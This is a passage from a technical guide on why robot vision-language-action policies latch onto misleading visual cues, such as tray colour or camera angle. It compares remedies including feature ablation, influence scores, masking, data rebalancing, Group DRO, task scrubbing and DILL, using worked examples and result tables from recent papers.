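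#### Switching a feature off

A feature that is active during a task might not affect what the robot does. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by switching off one feature at a time and running the robot in LIBERO. It compared features whose strength changed at important moments, such as a grasp, with randomly chosen ones.

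| Part of the model | Success without changes | Chosen feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Only the OpenVLA result is easy to interpret. In π0.5's backbone, switching off any single feature made little difference, probably because several features carry the same information. In its action expert, nearly all of the chosen features were essential for movement. So if a robot still follows the tray after an engineer switches off a "blue tray" feature, other features may be supplying the colour. If the robot stops working altogether, that doesn't show whether it was relying on the tray. An engineer still needs to count shortcuts in crossed trials, as in a test with real trays.

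The autoencoder may also leave out something the robot needs. At one middle layer of OpenVLA, the rebuilt activations captured 99.9% of the variation in the originals, but the robot never succeeded when it ran on them. When Jin and colleagues switched off features, they avoided this problem by adding only the resulting change to the original activations. They also tried such changes on a real arm, but kept them small because strong ones can make the arm swing dangerously. It is safer for an engineer to try them in simulation first.

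### Tracing a behaviour to the demonstrations

An engineer who has the training data as well as the model can look for the demonstrations that taught the robot to go to the wrong fixture. Removing each demonstration in turn and retraining would show its effect, but this would take 200 training runs in the two-tray example. *Influence* methods estimate the effect from a single trained model. They calculate how the parameters would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training, and how that would change the robot's action.

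The linear model of the two-tray cell, with inputs of ±1 for the instruction and ±10 for the tray, gives an example of such an estimate. In the first training step, each demonstration changes the two weights in proportion to its inputs multiplied by the right answer. One crossed trial pairs the instruction "left" with a grey tray, so its inputs are (+1, −10). A left-fixture demonstration with a blue tray, (+1, +10), changes the output of this trial in proportion to 1 × 1 + 10 × (−10) = −99, towards the wrong fixture.

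| Demonstration | Number | Change in output from each |
|---|---|---|
| Left fixture, blue tray | 95 | −99 |
| Right fixture, grey tray | 95 | −99 |
| Left fixture, grey tray | 5 | +101 |
| Right fixture, blue tray | 5 | +101 |

The total is −17,800, so the model goes right. All ten helpful demonstrations have the tray that is unusual for their job, and an engineer who looks at them side by side has a good chance of noticing this. The 190 harmful ones are good recordings of the task, and deleting everything with a negative score would leave the engineer with only ten demonstrations.

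In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind for robots. They run the trained policy repeatedly and record which runs succeed. For each demonstration, they estimate whether giving it more weight would make the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. Each demonstration gets one score for its effect on the robot's success, even though a single movement rarely decides whether a run succeeds. In experiments on physical robots, the scores helped separate demonstrations with a spurious correlation from the rest.

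The scores depend on which runs the engineer includes. If every run has a familiar pairing of job and tray, the tray rule nearly always leads to success, and the demonstrations that taught it will look helpful. The engineer therefore needs to include at least some runs in which the shortcut fails. A ranking also doesn't name the cue, so someone still has to work out what the top demonstrations have in common. Adebayo and colleagues included rankings of training examples in their 2022 study, and people who don't know what to look for can miss a cue in these rankings as easily as in a heatmap.

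## Removing the cue from the cell, the images and the data

Once an engineer knows which cue misleads the robot, they can remove it from the cell, the images or the data. Keeping the cell's surroundings constant takes the least work. Hiding the cue in the images usually requires another training run. Breaking the link between the cue and the job in the data requires new or edited demonstrations as well as retraining.

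### Fixing the surroundings

A factory can control its surroundings far better than a household can. Engineers can bolt the camera to a rigid bracket, put a hood over the cell to keep out daylight, stand a plain panel behind the work area and buy trays in one colour. These measures don't change the model. For example, bolting down the table would completely prevent errors by the policy that had memorised the height of a pen, but only until somebody replaced the table.

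Some surroundings matter more than others. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, trained policies on ordinary recordings and then changed one thing in the scene at a time, with 20 trials per condition:

| Policy and task | As recorded | New lighting | Extra objects | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | 40% | 35% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
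| π0, folding clothes | 60% | 50% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

π0 succeeded one or two fewer times out of 20 under the new lighting, and seven to ten fewer times with a new background or table surface. Diffusion Policy failed completely after any of these changes. An engineer therefore has to measure the effect of each change on the policy in the cell before deciding what to hold constant.

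The robot also has to do every job correctly at the fixed value. If the plant in the two-tray example buys only blue trays, the shortcut policy will take every part to the left fixture. The policy would work if the plant kept blue trays for left-fixture jobs and grey ones for right-fixture jobs, but then a delivery of the wrong trays would stop production.

To switch to blue trays safely, the engineer could record 90 more right-fixture demonstrations with them and retrain. The data would then contain 95 blue-tray demonstrations of each job, so a blue tray would no longer predict the job. But 95 of the 100 grey-tray demonstrations would still go to the right fixture. The policy could keep linking grey trays to that fixture without anybody noticing, and the fault would return when a grey tray reached the cell.

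### Hiding the cue from the model

Suppose the cue is the coloured card that the operator clips to the work table. The card always appears in the same corner of the fixed camera's picture, so the engineer can crop that corner out of all the recordings, retrain the policy on them and crop the live picture in the same way. This needs no new demonstrations. Cropping the live picture without retraining would only remove the cue the policy depends on. The retrained policy may switch to the next most convenient cue, such as the tray colour, so the engineer has to repeat the crossed tests for the other cues on the list.

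A crop can also follow the part, as Neuromeka's does with the target hole. But it depends on another model to locate the hole, and the policy cannot detect when that model picks the wrong one.

When an object can turn up anywhere in the picture, a program can find it and paint over it before the policy receives the image. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) does this while the robot is running, with a list of task objects that the program must leave alone. But the program may still erase an object the robot can't do the job without. If this happens in 2% of cycles, the robot's success rate can't exceed 98%, however good the policy is.

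#### Masks that are used only in training

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, avoid this danger by not altering the robot's live pictures. They trained a small network that takes an image and an instruction and gives each pixel a relevance score between 0 and 1, with high scores for the task's objects and the robot. People made the training examples by clicking on the relevant objects in a few frames, and a program extended the marks to the rest of the recording.

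While the policy trains on demonstrations, an extra term in the loss compares its attention with the mask:

L = L_action + λ Σ (aᵢ − wᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the share of the policy's attention that goes to patch i, wᵢ is that patch's share of the mask, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. Suppose an image has four patches, with the part in the second and the gripper in the third, so w is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Attention of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) gives a penalty of 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.30 before multiplying by λ. The penalty is zero when the attention matches the mask.

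The two terms conflicted in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, meaning that the change that would have improved the attention worked against the one that improved the movements. The training program removed the conflicting part each time, and training became unstable without this correction.

Sun and colleagues tested π0.5 on five tasks with a physical arm, using 300 demonstrations per task and 30 trials per condition. To change a scene, they added unused furniture parts or socks, or opened a cabinet door that had always been closed.

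| Task | Familiar scene, ordinary training | Familiar scene, with masks | Changed scene, ordinary training | Changed scene, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a drawer | 73% | 83% | 30% | 67% |
| Assembling a lamp | 57% | 67% | 20% | 53% |
| Assembling a table | 40% | 50% | 13% | 37% |
| Folding cloth | 67% | 73% | 47% | 57% |
| Putting clothes in a cabinet | 63% | 70% | 23% | 53% |

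Average success in the changed scenes rose from 27% to 53%. Cloth folding gained only three successes in 30 trials, which could be chance, but the overall improvement is clear. In eight simulated tasks with irrelevant objects on the table, π0.5's average success rate rose from 41% to 71%.

These tests added distractions to the scene but didn't pair a cue with the wrong job, so they don't measure the shortcut rate. After training, the policy's attention matched human-drawn masks much better, but the extra term rewards that match. Gerigk and colleagues' π0 kept its shortcut after they shifted its attention away from the images, so a better attention map can't replace a crossed test.

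A mask also works on whole regions of an image, so it can't remove only a property such as colour. In the two-tray cell, the part lies in the tray, so a mask that shows the robot enough to do its task will probably leave some of the tray visible. Converting the images to greyscale would remove the hue, but the blue and grey trays may still differ in brightness.

Sun and colleagues warn that their masks may be wrong when it is unclear what matters for the task, when objects are largely hidden, or when the scene is unlike the annotated ones. If the annotators forget to mark the edge of a fixture, training will discourage the policy from attending to something the robot has to avoid. The policy may still use the edge because it remains in the picture, but it couldn't if the mask blacked the edge out.

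#### Dropping a camera, or hiding it for part of the task

Sometimes most of the misleading information comes from one camera. *AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng et al., 2026) studied robots that had always taken object A to target A and object B to target B. When told to take object A to target B, π0.5 often headed for target A, so the object in the gripper had become a cue for the destination. The researchers attribute this partly to the wrist camera, which sees the object up close while the robot carries it.

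Removing the wrist camera altogether did not solve the problem, because π0.5's success on the four LIBERO suites fell from between 93% and 99% to less than 3%. With only the fixed camera removed, it still succeeded in 22% to 78% of trials. Peng and colleagues treat the drop without the wrist camera as evidence of a shortcut, but a close view is also useful for grasping.

A policy designed for one camera can do much better. In LIBERO-Plus, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera did almost as well as the two-camera version on the unchanged tasks, but far worse when the fixed camera moved. Dropping a camera can therefore remove one cue but make the robot more dependent on another.

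Peng and colleagues instead hid the wrist camera's picture only in the part of each demonstration where the robot places the object, and only during training. The policy then had to learn the destination from the fixed camera and the instruction, but could still learn to grasp with the close view. They also cut each demonstration into sub-tasks, such as "pick up the banana" and "place it on the plate", and trained on both the pieces and the whole. These are the average success rates in simulation:

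| Training of π0.5 | Trained tasks | New combinations, Spatial | New combinations, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| Wrist camera hidden while placing | 96.5% | 47.3% | 67.0% |
| Sub-tasks added | 96.6% | 51.6% | 67.5% |
| Both | 96.7% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

Hiding the camera raised success on new combinations by 12 and 20 percentage points and lowered success on the trained tasks by about one point. On a physical arm, the two methods together raised success on new combinations from 35% to 82.5%, while success on the trained tasks fell from 93.7% to 88.7%. Peng and colleagues didn't test hiding the camera by itself on the physical arm.

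In the physical tests, the robot put bananas and chewing gum on a plate or a tray, where a centimetre either way hardly matters. A robot that has to push a part into a tight fixture may need the wrist camera most while placing the part, but this method leaves that camera's images of placing out of training.

### Recording the missing combinations

If the robot needs to see the object that carries the cue, the engineer has to change what the cue predicts. In the two-tray example, this means recording more left-fixture jobs with grey trays and more right-fixture jobs with blue ones. Each of these rare pairings has five demonstrations and each common one has 95, so balancing them fully takes 90 more of each rare pairing, or 180 in all.

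| New demonstrations | Tray rule correct in | Information about the job from the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 of 200 (95%) | 0.71 bits |
| 40 | 190 of 240 (79%) | 0.26 bits |
| 90 | 190 of 290 (66%) | 0.07 bits |
| 180 | 190 of 380 (50%) | 0 bits |

The first 40 recordings remove more than half of the information, and the first 90 remove about nine tenths. An engineer short of time could therefore make 40 recordings, retrain and run a crossed test before recording more.

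The new session can introduce another cue. Suppose the engineer records only the rare pairings, and the cell got a new lamp after the first recordings. A blue tray then usually means left under the old lamp and always means right under the new one. Tray colour and lamp together would identify the job in 370 of the 380 demonstrations, even though neither does so alone. The engineer can prevent this by also recording some of the common pairings in the new session, in a mixed order.

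#### Bridging two sets of recordings

Sometimes the missing combinations can't be recorded, for instance because two plants use different camera positions and each makes only one of the parts. Xing and colleagues found that a third task can connect such recordings. Their demonstrations for π0 showed the tissue bag only from the left camera and the snack bag only from the right. They added demonstrations of putting paper in a basket, recorded from both cameras, but did not add the missing combinations.

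| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with the cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With the third object | 0 | 75% |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

This worked better than one would expect from counting combinations. A policy could still fit all the data by going to the basket when the instruction mentions paper and otherwise choosing between the bags by camera angle. Evidently π0 didn't learn that rule, perhaps because it already had to use the instruction to recognise the paper task. Xing and colleagues ran only ten trials per condition on one robot, so an engineer shouldn't count on a bridge to remove every shortcut.

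In the two-tray cell, a third job recorded with both tray colours could serve as the bridge. If the plant has no use for a third job, recording the rare pairings is more direct, and the engineer knows in advance how it will change the numbers.

### Editing the recordings

The synthetic viewpoints in the table come from a program that takes an image and estimates how the scene would look from another position. Xing and colleagues used it to create a right-camera version of every left-camera image, and vice versa. The robot's recorded movements stayed the same, and the method needed no additional time on the robot. It did a little worse than the third object, but with so few trials, the difference between 55% and 75% could easily be chance.

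They tried swapping objects too. In one set of 20 demonstrations, the robot put a banana on a plate on a yellow tablecloth, filmed from the left. In another set of 20, it did the same with a watermelon, without a tablecloth and filmed from the right. The editing took three steps:

1. Cut out the target objects from the first image of every demonstration and store them in a library.
2. Erase the object named in the instruction from each image and fill in the background behind it.
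3. Paste a different object from the library in the same place, then put the original object back somewhere else as a distraction.

On the physical robot, this reduced the shortcut degree from 0.8 to about 0.25. Xing and colleagues measured whether the robot went to the right object, not whether it completed the task, because their simplified editing was too imprecise for that. Another limit is that the gripper movement was recorded with the original object, and a movement that picks up a banana won't necessarily pick up a watermelon.

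Changing the colour of a tray is easier because the movement doesn't depend on it. If a program copies each of the 200 demonstrations and changes the tray in the copy to the other colour, every pairing of job and tray will have exactly 100 demonstrations. But 95 of the 100 grey trays in left-fixture jobs will be edited, compared with 5 of the 100 in right-fixture jobs. If the editing leaves a faint edge around the tray, a policy can still identify the job from the edge and the colour together. The engineer can make this less likely by running the unedited trays through the same program, so that all the trays carry similar traces.

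#### Generated videos and the harm from unfaithful ones

Editing programs can also replace everything around the task. Tong and colleagues start with a recording from several cameras and use an image editor to change the first frame from the main camera, for example to show the scene at dusk. A video generator then produces the rest of the recording in the new style. It follows the outlines in the original video to preserve the movements of the arm and objects, and it regularly exchanges information between the camera views to keep them consistent.

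Errors in such a video can be harmful because the recorded movements stay the same when the images change. If the generator shifts a part by 1 cm, the example teaches the policy to close the gripper 1 cm away from where the part appears. Tong and colleagues also warn that visible flaws and impossible movements can become new misleading cues.

Researchers trained π0 to fold cloth with different amounts of generated video and measured the error between its predicted movements and the recorded ones. Their robustness score rises as the error in unfamiliar scenes falls, but drops if the error in familiar scenes grows.

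| Generated videos per real one | Error in familiar scenes | Error in unfamiliar scenes | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0700 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0242 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 | 41.5 |

Most of the benefit came with the first generated video per real one. The sharp drop at three is harder to explain because the score largely recovers at four. It may be partly due to chance differences between training runs. The quality of the videos also mattered. The best scores with two other generators were 35.2 and 22.4, and only replacing the background gave 14.8.

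Tong and colleagues propose using a measure of how consistent the images' features are to choose the mixture before training. They report that this measure correlates with robustness, but across the six mixtures in the table the correlation is only about 0.14, or about 0.6 without the mixture with no generated videos. Training a few candidates and testing them on the robot is more reliable, although each of these training runs took about 50 hours on eight high-end graphics cards.

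On the physical robot, adding generated videos to the real recordings raised π0's success at picking up a toy from 40% to 70% in the familiar scene, from 35% to 70% under new lighting, and from 5% to 85% with a new background. Diffusion Policy, which had failed in every changed scene, succeeded in 70% to 85% of those trials. Tong and colleagues compared their mixture only with unaugmented recordings in these tests, so the results support using generated videos in general, but not their way of choosing the ratio.

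### Which kinds of variety help

Recording time is limited, so it matters which combinations an engineer adds first. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, examined which parts of an instruction policies neglect. They trained six policies on data in which two properties always went together, such as each colour with one kind of object. Then they gave an impossible instruction. Told to grasp the blue cup when the scene held only a blue star and a red cup, a policy that reached for the star was following the colour, and one that reached for the cup was following the object. With N₁ and N₂ for the number of times each property won, the score is

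(N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

When colour was set against object, π0.5 scored 57%, so it followed colour in about 79 of every 100 such choices. All six policies favoured colour over object, size and position. Colour and the verb, such as "push" or "lift", were usually close to a tie. Five of the six policies neglected size the most.

Colour was part of the instruction in these tests, whereas the tray's colour is irrelevant to the job. The tests are still a reason to put colours near the top of any list of suspected cues.

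Qi and colleagues then used the ranking to plan recordings. For example, if a policy relies on colour rather than size, they record one size in every colour, plus other combinations that cover the remaining sizes. With the same number of simulated demonstrations, this method beat the best alternative by ten percentage points for colour and object, and by seven for colour and position. When all five properties varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way did better than 800 chosen by the other methods. They also report better results on a physical arm with half the demonstrations.

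The plan didn't always help. For verb and size, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of trials with the plan and 68% with randomly chosen combinations. Qi and colleagues suggest that size is hard to learn because it depends on comparing objects. A factory that has no reason to suspect a particular property can therefore start with randomly chosen combinations, provided that each job occurs with several values of every suspected cue.

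Varying everything would take too many demonstrations. Xing and colleagues recommend holding constant whatever is unimportant or hard to vary, and systematically varying the rest. A factory could keep one camera position and one lamp, and record every job with each of several tray colours, part positions and wordings of the instruction.

### A rule for choosing

1. If the plant controls the cue and the robot does every job correctly at one fixed value, fix the cue at that value. Treat any later change to it like a change to the robot's program.
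2. If the plant can't control the cue but the robot never needs the part of the picture that contains it, crop or mask that part and retrain. Choose a mask that works only during training if a wrong mask could hide something the robot needs.
3. If the robot has to see the object that carries the cue, break the link in the data. Record the missing combinations where possible, use a bridging task where they can't be recorded, and edit images when the cue can change without changing the movement.

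An engineer can also use an easy remedy while preparing a better one. In the two-tray cell, the plant could keep each job in its usual tray for another week while the operator records the first 40 demonstrations of the rare pairings.

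## Changing the training so that the cue is ignored

Ordinary training lowers the average loss. In the two-tray example, the tray rule is wrong in all ten demonstrations that have the unusual tray, but these are only 5% of the 200, so the errors barely affect the average. An engineer who can't hide the tray or record enough new demonstrations can instead change what the training rewards.

### Giving the rare pairings more weight

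Job and tray colour divide the demonstrations into four groups, two of 95 and two of 5. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss over all the demonstrations with the average loss in whichever group has the highest one:

minimise over θ: max over g of [ (1/n_g) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

The sum covers the n_g demonstrations in group g. Suppose one policy follows the tray, while another follows the instruction but gets 10% of every group wrong. Ordinary training selects the tray policy because its overall error is only 5%. Group DRO selects the instruction policy because its error is 10% in every group, while the tray policy's error is 100% in its worst group.

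*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to train with this objective that takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Each group has a weight. The program multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If η is 0.1 and the loss stays at 0.1 in each of two common groups and 2.3 in each of two rare ones, ten rounds would change the weights from 25% each to about 5% for each common group and 45% for each rare one.

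*Reweighting* is simpler and uses fixed weights. Each rare demonstration counts 95/5 = 19 times, so every group has the same total weight and the tray rule's weighted error rises from 5% to 50%. This balances the loss as recording the 180 missing demonstrations would, but each rare group still has only five different recordings.

A large model can memorise the recordings with unusual pairings, recognising each by some detail such as the exact position of the part, and follow the tray everywhere else. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, and multiplying the loss on those recordings by 19 still leaves it close to zero. Reweighting and Group DRO therefore do little to correct the policy, which will still follow the tray when it encounters an unusual pairing it hasn't memorised.

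Sagawa and colleagues observed this in a network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network classified every training picture correctly, but only 60.0% of the test pictures in its worst group. In a second task, the network had to recognise hair colour, with gender as the misleading cue. Its test accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and Group DRO.

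The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping early or by adding a strong penalty on large parameters. With that penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7% in the worst group of the hair-colour task. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, because it gave up the rare group to keep a good average. After tuning each method, the researchers got these accuracies in the worst group:

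| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four percentage points. Reweighting failed on the sentences, apparently because the fixed weights overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the others.

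None of these tasks involved a robot, and even the smallest group had 56 examples. The researchers also used extra examples from the rare groups to decide when to stop training. An engineer with five recordings per rare pairing can hardly set any aside for this, so they would have to choose between versions of the policy by running crossed trials.

Faulty recordings do more harm under Group DRO. If one of the five left-fixture demonstrations with a grey tray has the wrong instruction, 20% of that group is wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a group with very noisy labels either keeps a higher loss than the others or leads the model to overfit the noise. The engineer should therefore watch all ten rare recordings before giving them more weight. Neither method could help if the tray had matched the job every time, because there would be no rare recordings to weight.

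### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. A model that relies on the wrong cue may still have a good feature for the right one, but with a small weight. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed that retraining only this layer on a small balanced dataset could match more elaborate methods on image benchmarks, including the bird photographs.

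Suppose the foundry's inspection model has one feature that is +1 for a crack and −1 for none, and another that is +1 for yellow light and −1 for white. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and a positive total means "cracked". A cracked casting under white light scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it passes. The engineer now photographs 25 castings in each of the four combinations of crack and light, and retrains only the two weights. In these photographs the light doesn't predict whether a casting is cracked, so the weights move to 1 and 0, and the same casting scores +1.

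The last layer of a real network may have thousands of features, enough to memorise 100 photographs, so it also needs a penalty on large weights. The photographs should be new to the network, because its earlier layers may have memorised the ones used to train them.

Last-layer retraining fails if the earlier layers have no useful feature for cracks. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits and vehicles, for example, had learned nothing useful about the vehicles. In a robot policy, Gerigk and colleagues found that the camera angle was already pushing the action towards the cue in the early layers, so the choice between two fixtures may be made well before the last layer. Last-layer retraining is therefore a more natural choice for an inspection model than for a VLA.

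### Penalising reliance on marked regions

If a person can mark where the cue appears in an image, the training can penalise the model for responding to that region. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017 in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A simplified version of the loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ mᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is 1 for a pixel in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how much the output changes when pixel i changes slightly. If a model's output is 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and only x₂, a pixel on the coloured card on the work table, is marked, the penalty is 2² = 4 before multiplying by λ. Reducing the second weight to 0.1 lowers the penalty to 0.01. The first weight doesn't affect the penalty because x₁ is not marked.

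Sun and colleagues used masks in training to guide the policy's attention, whereas this penalty acts on the policy's output. One mask is enough for a card that always appears in the same corner of a fixed camera's picture. A wrist camera needs a new mask for every frame. In the two-tray cell, the mask can't cover the tray if the robot needs the tray's edges.

Where possible, cropping the card out of the picture is more reliable than the penalty. The penalty accounts for only very small changes to each pixel, so a model can have a low penalty and its output can still change when somebody removes the whole card. The engineer should test for this by covering the card and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes.

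### Task scrubbing

*Task scrubbing*, from Gerigk and colleagues, requires no mask and no list of cues. It makes the job harder to identify from the images during training, so that the policy relies more on the instruction. In the two-tray cell, it would work like this:

1. The VLA's vision encoder turns the camera images into lists of numbers. Before these reach the backbone's language layers, the program averages them into a single list.
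2. A small classifier with two layers receives this average and predicts whether the job is "left" or "right". It never receives the instruction.
3. Training adjusts the classifier to predict the job as well as it can.
4. At the same time, training adjusts the vision encoder to make the classifier's predictions worse.
5. The policy also learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements, as usual, with both the images and the instruction as input.

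The total loss is

L = L_action + w L_task

L_action is the ordinary imitation loss, L_task is the classifier's loss and w sets how strongly the scrubbing acts. Adding the two losses would normally improve both, so the program puts a *gradient-reversal layer* between the classifier and the encoder. This layer changes nothing when the images pass forwards through the network. When the corrections pass backwards, it flips their sign, so each encoder parameter θ changes in proportion to

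−( ∂L_action/∂θ − w ∂L_task/∂θ )

Suppose the two derivatives are 0.3 and 0.8, and w is 0.5. Ordinary training would lower the parameter in proportion to 0.3. With scrubbing, the bracket is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, so training raises the parameter slightly. This change makes the movements somewhat less accurate, but it also makes the job harder to identify from the image.

SmolVLA normally keeps its vision encoder fixed, so the reversed corrections can't change it. The researchers therefore added a small trainable network after the encoder for the corrections to act on. This network's output starts at zero, which leaves the model unchanged at the beginning of training. The network adds negligible computation.

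#### Why the cue remains in the model

The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but Gerigk and colleagues could still use probes to identify the job from the images afterwards. Removing every trace of two camera angles would be infeasible because they differ so much.

Their explanation is that the encoder changes how it represents the cue each time the classifier learns to identify the job from the images. The part of the model that produces movements therefore receives an unstable signal from the cue and a stable one from the instruction, so the policy comes to depend on the instruction.

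They tracked this with a measure called *language share*:

language share = |S_L| / ( |S_L| + |S_V| )

S_L is how far the activations behind the movement shift from one job towards the other when only the instruction changes, and S_V is how far they shift when only the visual cue changes. The instruction's share is S_L / (S_L + S_V), so shifts of 3 and 1 would give 75%. The share rose sharply with scrubbing, but rose too little or fell without it. This is good evidence that the instruction gained influence, but it doesn't prove that the encoder's instability was the reason. Proving that would require a comparison with an encoder that hides the cue without constantly changing.

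#### Results in simulation

On the two LIBERO tasks with the largest difference in camera angle, the average results over three training runs changed as follows:

| Policy | Success in crossed tests | Shortcut rate | Success in training combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA without pretraining on actions | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 34% → 66% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
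| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

π0 stopped following the camera angle altogether and lost almost nothing in the familiar combinations. It still failed in about half of the crossed trials, so removing the shortcut didn't make it fully competent from the swapped angle.

The averages for π0.5 combine very different runs. Scrubbing worked with two of the three random seeds, but the third run kept a shortcut rate of roughly 80% to 90%. Ordinary success also fell by 21 percentage points. An engineer who scrubs π0.5 therefore has to train it several times and run crossed tests on each version.

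In a second simulator, RoboTwin, the cue was instead the background color. A two-armed robot had to place a block on a left or right mat, and the background was brown for one job and white for the other. Scrubbing raised π0's success in crossed tests from 0% to 62% and cut its shortcut rate from 100% to 0%, but π0.5 still had a shortcut rate of 39%. Scrubbing also reduced ordinary success more than in the first simulator, from 94% to 85% for π0, from 97% to 57% for π0.5, and from 95% to 50% for SmolVLA without pretraining on actions.

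#### Results on a physical robot

Gerigk and colleagues also scrubbed the two policies that had learned to place a cup on the left or right. When both the cup's colour and a blue towel indicated the side, SmolVLA's success rate in crossed tests rose from 47.5% to 92.5%. The version with the older backbone improved from 0 to 40 successes in 40 crossed trials. Both policies' shortcut rates fell to zero. Each policy's ordinary success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, or one trial in 40.

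These effects are large, but they come from single trained policies, and all of those were versions of SmolVLA, the model that had responded best in simulation. They are not evidence that scrubbing would work on a physical robot with π0.5, the least reliable case.

The researchers chose w separately for each model and setting by training with one seed and comparing the results in crossed tests, so the published scores may slightly overstate how well the method works. More importantly, the engineer needs to know the cue to run those tests, even though the training itself uses only the job labels. Gerigk and colleagues say that how to set w from ordinary trials is still an open problem.

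Scrubbing also affects anything in the images that reveals the job, including information the policy should use. If the shape of the part determined which fixture it belonged in, scrubbing would discourage the policy from using the shape. All the experiments had just two jobs, and the instruction fully identified each one.

#### Penalising attention to the images

A more direct approach is to add a penalty to the loss for the policy's average attention to the images, so that training reduces it. This worked fairly well for SmolVLA, which succeeded in 67% of crossed tests, compared with 73% after scrubbing. π0 and π0.5 mostly kept their shortcuts and succeeded in only 3% and 0% of crossed tests, compared with 48% and 28% after scrubbing.

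The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers tuned w for every model but used one fixed strength for the attention penalty. Still, a stronger penalty might not have helped, because the instruction was already dominant according to their measure of language share.

### DILL: specifying which changes are irrelevant

Kim and colleagues, the group that repeated the LIBERO camera test (not the Neuromeka team), developed Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL). The method starts from a list of visual changes that shouldn't affect the movement, such as a different viewpoint, background, lighting or amount of image noise.

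A program applies these changes to short clips from existing robot recordings, and two video encoders train on the results. The *task encoder* has to give similar outputs for the same clip with two different changes. The *domain encoder* has to give similar outputs for different clips with the same change. For each clip, the loss is

−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the clip's output and its partner's, the sum covers the partner and the other clips in the batch, and τ is a constant. If the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 for the only other clip, with τ at 0.5, the fraction is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If the two similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.69. Another term discourages the two encoders from storing the same information.

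The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few moments of the demonstration. It also forms a description of the current scene, which training keeps separate from the domain encoder's output. The robot's movements depend only on that prediction and this description. The encoders aren't needed once the robot is running.

In the LIBERO test with swapped camera angles, the researchers compared the full method with ordinary training and with versions that lacked some of its parts:

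| Training | Success, training combinations | Success, swapped angles | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary, with the altered recordings added | 82% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Predicting the future with a general video encoder | 76% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without predicting the future | 50% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 0.05 |

The second row shows that the altered recordings alone weren't enough to remove the shortcut. Predicting the future improved ordinary success but wasn't what removed the shortcut. Full DILL's ordinary success was 16 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training on the same recordings.

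In the physical test that linked the target's colour to the camera angle, DILL raised success in crossed trials from 29.7% to 80.2%, and the robot never went to the target associated with the camera angle. The encoders had not been trained on any recordings from that robot. This is encouraging for a factory because the encoders can be reused, and training them took 273 hours on a high-end graphics card. Fine-tuning the policy took 42% more compute than usual.

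Viewpoint was on the list of irrelevant changes, so these tests don't show how well DILL handles an unlisted cue. A separate physical test used moving backgrounds, cast shadows and clutter in front of the task, none of which were on the list. DILL's success rate was 82.0%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary training, but these changes made the scene harder without acting as cues for the wrong job.

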